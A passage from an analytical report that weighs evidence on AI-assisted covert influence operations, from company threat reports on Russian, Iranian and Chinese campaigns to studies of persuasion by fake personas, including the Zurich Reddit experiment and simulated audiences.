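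The Iranian operation used the model more directly on what readers saw. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) described how the operators used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to editors. Writing as at least seven invented journalists, they placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Acceptance by editors gave the operation a better rating than LKM Company's network, which had published thousands of articles on its own sites and reached only Category Two. But Johnson noted that few of the Iranian articles drew many comments or much reaction on social media, so the better rating did not necessarily mean many attentive readers.

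A few credible fronts probably reach more outsiders than many fake commenters. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI checked the campaigns described in the operators' internal reports, and those that placed stories in established media appeared to have reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. The campaigns had different messages, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the front, but it is consistent with what happened within "Trolling Stone" and "No Bell".

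But credibility is harder to produce than text. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reported that the institute's website listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of it. Adlam's *OpenAI Exposes Russian Influence Campaign Behind Fake Think Tank* reported that 34 of the 36 articles investigators reviewed were copies, and that the operators used ChatGPT mainly for promotional posts. Anyone who emailed one of the listed experts could have exposed the institute. Dark Clark avoided this weakness by hiring real researchers, which costs far more than generating text.

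Language models can still make fronts less work to run. A small team with a chatbot can manage seven journalists who need polished English and a steady supply of pitches. Commenters can also reach a popular account's audience by replying to its posts. The "Trolling Stone" accounts posted complaints about the cult leader's treatment under Rolling Stone Argentina's posts about music, where ordinary fans would see them, and one person replied "eh????".

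### What the threat reports can miss

Most of this evidence comes from two companies that can see only how their own models are used. The anti-Takaichi material OpenAI found online didn't appear to come from ChatGPT, and OpenAI learned of the campaign only because someone used ChatGPT to edit paperwork for it. Anthropic can watch an operation being built but must rely on public sources and other companies to find out what happened after launch.

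Companies also ban some operations before they have had time to grow, so a low rating may reflect an early ban rather than a lack of potential. Anthropic gives this explanation for LKM Company, but it is only partly convincing. Most of that network's fake commenters dated from June and July 2025, and Anthropic's report covers bans from December onwards, so the network had at least four months to find an audience.

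A more serious problem is that the most successful operations may be the least likely to appear in any report. Several of the operators Anthropic caught had named their employers or institutions while talking to Claude, and more careful ones would be harder to identify. Some of Dark Clark's campaigns, for example, had no public link to Russia until OpenAI read the operators' internal reports, although Ecuadorian fact-checkers had already examined one of its false stories in March 2026. Dark Clark is the highest-rated operation in OpenAI's records, but it might still be missing from them if the operators had written those reports in a word processor.

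Selection can also make the average operation look more successful than it is, if a company picks out notable cases, as Anthropic did, and leaves out dull failures. Without knowing how many cases each company left out, nobody can tell whether this bias is larger than the opposite one. The ratings are evidence about particular operations, but a poor basis for estimating what share of all operations fail.

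Companies may also choose a case because it affects their own business. OpenAI's June 2026 report covers two Chinese campaigns that targeted its interests. In the first, accounts posing as Americans complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills, often beside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI depends on such data centres. In the second, "Tech and Tariffs", accounts criticised American technology policy, and OpenAI connected them to a network on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

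OpenAI's finding that the campaigns had little reach is fairly believable, since a company wanting to discredit its critics would have had more reason to exaggerate. X had also independently suspended accounts in the network. But reach can't explain why OpenAI devoted a whole report to campaigns whose only rating was Category One. The company acknowledges that the operators were exploiting concerns Americans already had. Its evidence doesn't support the conclusion a careless reader might draw, that opposition to data centres is a Chinese invention.

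The sceptical argument is weakest where the accounts are real. In what some researchers call cyborg propaganda, an organiser has a language model write many versions of a message, and real supporters post them under their own names. The supporters already have friends and followers, so the organiser doesn't have to build an audience, and a platform searching for fake accounts will find none. Unlike union members who all send the same letter, these supporters post texts that look unrelated, so readers may think each of them came up with the argument alone.

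Using real people doesn't guarantee an audience, though. Anthropic noted that Kenyan agencies commonly pay local influencers to push a message, and the Kenyan network it banned appears to have included some. Anthropic still found no sign that the tweets had reached anyone outside the network.

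## Do fake personas change opinions or behaviour?

A Breakout rating doesn't measure how a message affects the people who see it. A campaign can have an "impact" in four ways, and each requires different evidence.

- A reader changes their mind about an issue, or votes differently. The best evidence would come from putting the posts in the ordinary feeds of a random half of a group, then comparing the two halves weeks later.
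- A reader changes their estimate of what other people believe. Researchers would need to ask exposed and unexposed readers how popular a view is, and compare their answers with a real poll.
- A false claim gets into the news or into policy-making. Investigators would need to trace it from the fake source to a journalist or politician, with some reason to think it would not have got there anyway.
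- A target gives up or goes quiet. Researchers would need to compare the target's activity before and after the attack with that of similar people whom nobody attacked.

A campaign can have one of these effects without the others. A reader may keep her own view but decide that few people share it and stop voicing it. Accounts that convince nobody can still drive a dissident offline.

### Russian accounts on Twitter

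The best field evidence on opinions and votes predates language models. The Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts around the 2016 US election, and two research teams later checked whether people who came across them on Twitter had changed.

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied 1,496 Americans who had shared their Twitter names with a polling firm. The firm surveyed them in April 2016 and just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from all the accounts these people followed and used Twitter's own list to identify those from Russian accounts.

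One per cent of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70 per cent of exposures to the Russian posts. Strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, though the median respondent had none, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media.

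The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or their votes. They estimated the change in support for Trump at −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from −1.15 to 0.78. A gain of 0.78 points would matter in a close state, but the estimate applies only to Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults.

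Failing to detect an effect doesn't prove there was none. For 17 of 18 measures of attitude, Eady and colleagues could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. But the field experiments on targeted issue advertising that they cite found effects of about 0.01 standard deviations, far too small for this study to exclude. The researchers also knew only which posts were available in a person's feed, not which ones they read. And because the most exposed people were mostly committed Republicans, who had little room to move towards Trump, the results are weak evidence about undecided voters.

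Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, studied 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. They compared surveys from October and November 2017 on six measures, including feelings about the other party, opinions on issues and the political accounts people followed. Interacting with Russian accounts made no detectable difference to any of the six.

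That result is weaker than the sample size suggests. The main analysis compared 44 people who first interacted with a Russian account between the two surveys with 1,106 others. A simple comparison of groups that size would usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. A second analysis, covering February 2016 to April 2018, increased the smaller group from 44 to 213 and again detected no effect, but it could measure only where people placed themselves on a five-point ideology scale. Twitter had also suspended many of the Russian accounts by late 2017.

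In both studies, the people with the most contact were already partisan or had one-sided networks. This is good evidence that the Russian campaign mostly failed to reach the people it might have persuaded, though an operator with better targeting might reach them.

*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper reporting that users tweeted at a different rate and in a different tone after the agency's bots contacted them. The working paper describes this finding as correlational, and people can tweet differently without changing their opinions.

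### AI-written articles in surveys

In a survey experiment, researchers decide at random who reads what, so the results aren't skewed by partisans seeking out propaganda. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six articles from covert campaigns that probably originated in Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults read articles on two of the topics and said whether they agreed with the main claim of each. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. They also rated the claims for the other four topics without reading about them, which provided the baseline.

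| What participants read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from a better-written prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Better prompt, best of three articles per topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3 therefore came close to the human propagandists with almost no help. Current models are far stronger, so they would probably do at least as well. The last row overstates GPT-3's performance, though, because the researchers used the survey's own results to choose the best articles. The highest of three noisy scores partly reflects luck, and a propagandist who hadn't run the survey would not know which article to pick.

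The 19-point rise for unselected GPT-3 articles can't be applied to a social media feed. Survey participants were given a whole article, often about something they had probably never considered, and answered a question about it immediately. In a feed, most people scroll past such an article. Suppose one in a hundred people who had it in their feeds read it and responded as strongly as the survey participants. Agreement across the whole group would rise by about 0.2 points, or less if the effect faded or a reply rebutted the claim. The survey's findings are therefore consistent with the view that reaching an audience is the main constraint on influence operations.

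Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, tested articles from a real influence operation. DC Weekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, copied other sites' articles almost word for word until September 2023, when it began using GPT-3 to rewrite them. Its output then more than doubled. The researchers picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it, and showed them to 880 American adults. Both sets substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

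This is useful evidence that the extra volume did not obviously reduce quality. But the site's earlier articles came largely from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian broadcaster RT. The researchers were therefore comparing rewritten articles with copied ones, which doesn't show how a model compares with a propagandist who writes original text. With only ten articles on each side, they could also have missed a modest difference.

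Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether a message persuades people less when they know a machine wrote it. They showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, and told some that an AI had written them and others that a human expert had. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reported that the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. The labels made no difference, even though most participants believed them. This suggests that pretending a person wrote a message adds little to its effect. But an "expert" label tells readers much less about the supposed writer than a persona with a life story does, so the result may not apply to detailed personas.

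### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested personas with life stories on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran 34 accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how language models wrote sixteen candidate replies to each post, another model ranked them, and the system posted the top-ranked one after a random delay. In one version of the experiment, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts so that the reply could be tailored to them.

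The accounts claimed professional authority, described personal trauma, and presented themselves as members of racial, religious or political groups. None of them disclosed that a model was writing.

The Zurich team measured persuasion by counting deltas, which users of the forum award to comments that have changed their view. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 per account. A delta is better evidence of persuasion than a like, because the person is stating, outside a survey, that their mind has changed. But people who post on this forum have asked for counter-arguments, which makes them unusually open to persuasion. A delta can also reward a small concession or a well-made point, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted. One of the models had been trained on comments that had won deltas, so it may have learned to earn them without necessarily changing minds.

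The experiment had ended before the ethical backlash began, according to Jaidka and Ahmed's chronology, although their paper's abstract and many other accounts say the backlash halted it. The Zurich team told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after the last comments, and the moderators made it public on 26 April. The backlash stopped the results from being published. The researchers withdrew their draft paper, Reddit banned the accounts, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. Critics objected that the team had experimented on people without consent, broken the forum's rule against undisclosed automation, invented traumatic histories and profiled users. Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

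Reddit later let the moderators release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them. The account claimed an identity for itself in 43 per cent and referred to the identity of the other person or of some group in 46 per cent. Two-thirds did at least one of these. About 65 per cent appealed to personal experience and 75 per cent to outside sources, while only 4 per cent cited formal credentials. About 93 per cent disagreed with or corrected the other person, often after conceding a point.

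Jaidka and Ahmed argue that this differs sharply from how people write on the forum, where most counter-arguments make no claim to authority. Their figures for human writers come from earlier studies rather than the same threads, so the size of the gap is uncertain. They used a language model to label the comments, but two people checked a sample of the hardest labels and mostly agreed with it. Their analysis is good evidence of how models behave when told to persuade and to set ethics aside, but they did not test which tactics won deltas, so it can't show that the invented identities were what persuaded people.

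### False crowds

The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so almost every one was the only planted comment in its discussion. The Zurich team therefore tested how persuasive a single stranger could be, whereas astroturfing depends on making it look as if many people agree.

Earlier experiments did test false crowds, using forged comments beneath news articles. *Forged Examples as Disinformation* (Zerback and Töpfl, 2021) covered Syria's use of toxic gas, manipulation of the 2016 US election, and the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, who once worked for Russian intelligence. A few comments were enough to shift readers' estimates of public opinion in the intended direction.

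In a related experiment with 2,353 people, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (*The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, 2021) found that pro-Russian comments could also change readers' own opinions and make them less certain. In both experiments, the researchers warned some participants beforehand. The only one of the three kinds of warning that worked rebutted the same arguments the participants were about to read, and its effect soon faded.

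These results support Schroeder and colleagues' concern that fabricated consensus is the main danger of AI swarms. They also suggest that an operator needs only a handful of personas in the right place, and people could run that many long before language models existed. As in the propaganda surveys, though, the researchers showed participants the comments. A reader of a real news site may never open the comments, or may find many genuine ones that disagree with the fake ones.

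Lev Muchnik, Sean Taylor and Sinan Aral avoided this problem by experimenting on a working news-aggregation site without its users' knowledge. MIT News reported in 2013 that they had randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. After a false upvote, the next viewer was 32 per cent more likely to rate the comment favourably, and the comment's final rating was 25 per cent higher on average. False downvotes had no lasting effect, because other users corrected them. False upvotes snowballed on some topics, including politics, but not on economics or general news.

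This is the strongest evidence that a fake signal of approval changes what real people do, since it combines random assignment with ordinary behaviour. But the behaviour was only a click, and someone who upvotes a comment about taxes hasn't necessarily changed their view of taxes. The researchers attributed part of the rise to more people voting rather than to changed opinions. The practical danger is probably that, on a site that ranks comments by votes, a few sockpuppets voting early could decide which comments everyone else reads.

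Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger ran a similar test on Reddit, described in Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*. Every two minutes for five months, their program found the newest post and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. They concluded that sites need counter-measures against such manipulation.

### Simulated audiences

None of these experiments exposed real people to a large crowd of model-written personas over weeks or months. Doing so covertly would raise the same objections as the Zurich study. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated the audience instead. Its main runs had 10,000 model-driven "civilians" on an artificial social network, with and without 1,000 operators running a campaign. Each civilian had a score from 0 to 10 for each opinion the campaign targeted.

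When a civilian came across a relevant post, a language model judged it, and the software changed the civilian's score by

Δ = *p* × *τ* × *u* × *r* × *λ* × *d* × *γ*.

Here *p* is how persuasive the judge found the post, *τ* is the civilian's trust in its source, *u* is a weight for that civilian, *r* is a discount for repetition, *λ* is an update rate the researchers set, *d* is the direction in which the post pushes, and *γ* is the judge's confidence.

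Over 13 pairs of runs, the campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132, compared with the runs without operators. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336 points. All three results were statistically significant, but this means only that they recurred across simulations. The formula shifts civilians' opinions whenever they see a post that the judge rates as relevant and persuasive, so adding 1,000 accounts that write such posts will almost inevitably shift the average. Doubling *λ* would double the shift from each post. The campaign also had one operator for every ten civilians and reached about half of them, which few real campaigns could achieve.

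Olejnik and colleagues say that their results don't estimate real-world persuasion. They built the system to let researchers trace a campaign from post to exposure to recorded effect and see which assumptions matter. It can do that without predicting how people would react.

A simulation in which the models' responses determined how far opinions moved would have a different weakness. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people gave their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts or weight-loss drugs, read three messages from peers, and gave their views again. The researchers then gave language models each person's profile and the same messages, and asked for the response that person would give. The models reproduced the changes in people's views poorly. Those changes were small, and towards more balanced positions.

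### News, policy and silence

DC Weekly provides one of the clearer cases of a planted claim reaching politicians. Wack and colleagues report that the site helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. The story's path from the fake news site to legislators is well documented, but there is no evidence that it changed a vote on aid to Ukraine. The site's thousands of AI-written articles probably served mainly to make it look like a working newspaper.

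Public alarm about a campaign can also have political consequences. Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's Twitter campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, and so giving them a reason to doubt the election. This is plausible but hard to test, because Russia also hacked and leaked emails, and Americans had many other reasons for distrust.

There is even less evidence on whether fake personas silence people. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* compared Twitter users who had interacted with probable bots in discussions of protests by the climate group Extinction Rebellion with similar users who had not. Contact with bots made the tone of supporters and neutral users more negative, but supporters did not post less, and under the loosest definition of a bot they posted more.

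Hostile replies evidently didn't silence this movement's supporters in general, but the supporters were a large group, and many had only passing contact with a bot. In the cases described in OpenAI's February report, operators singled out Chinese dissidents by name, and some of those dissidents reportedly posted less or gave up. A few people who stopped posting altogether would barely change an average across many users, and they may be the people a government most wants to silence.
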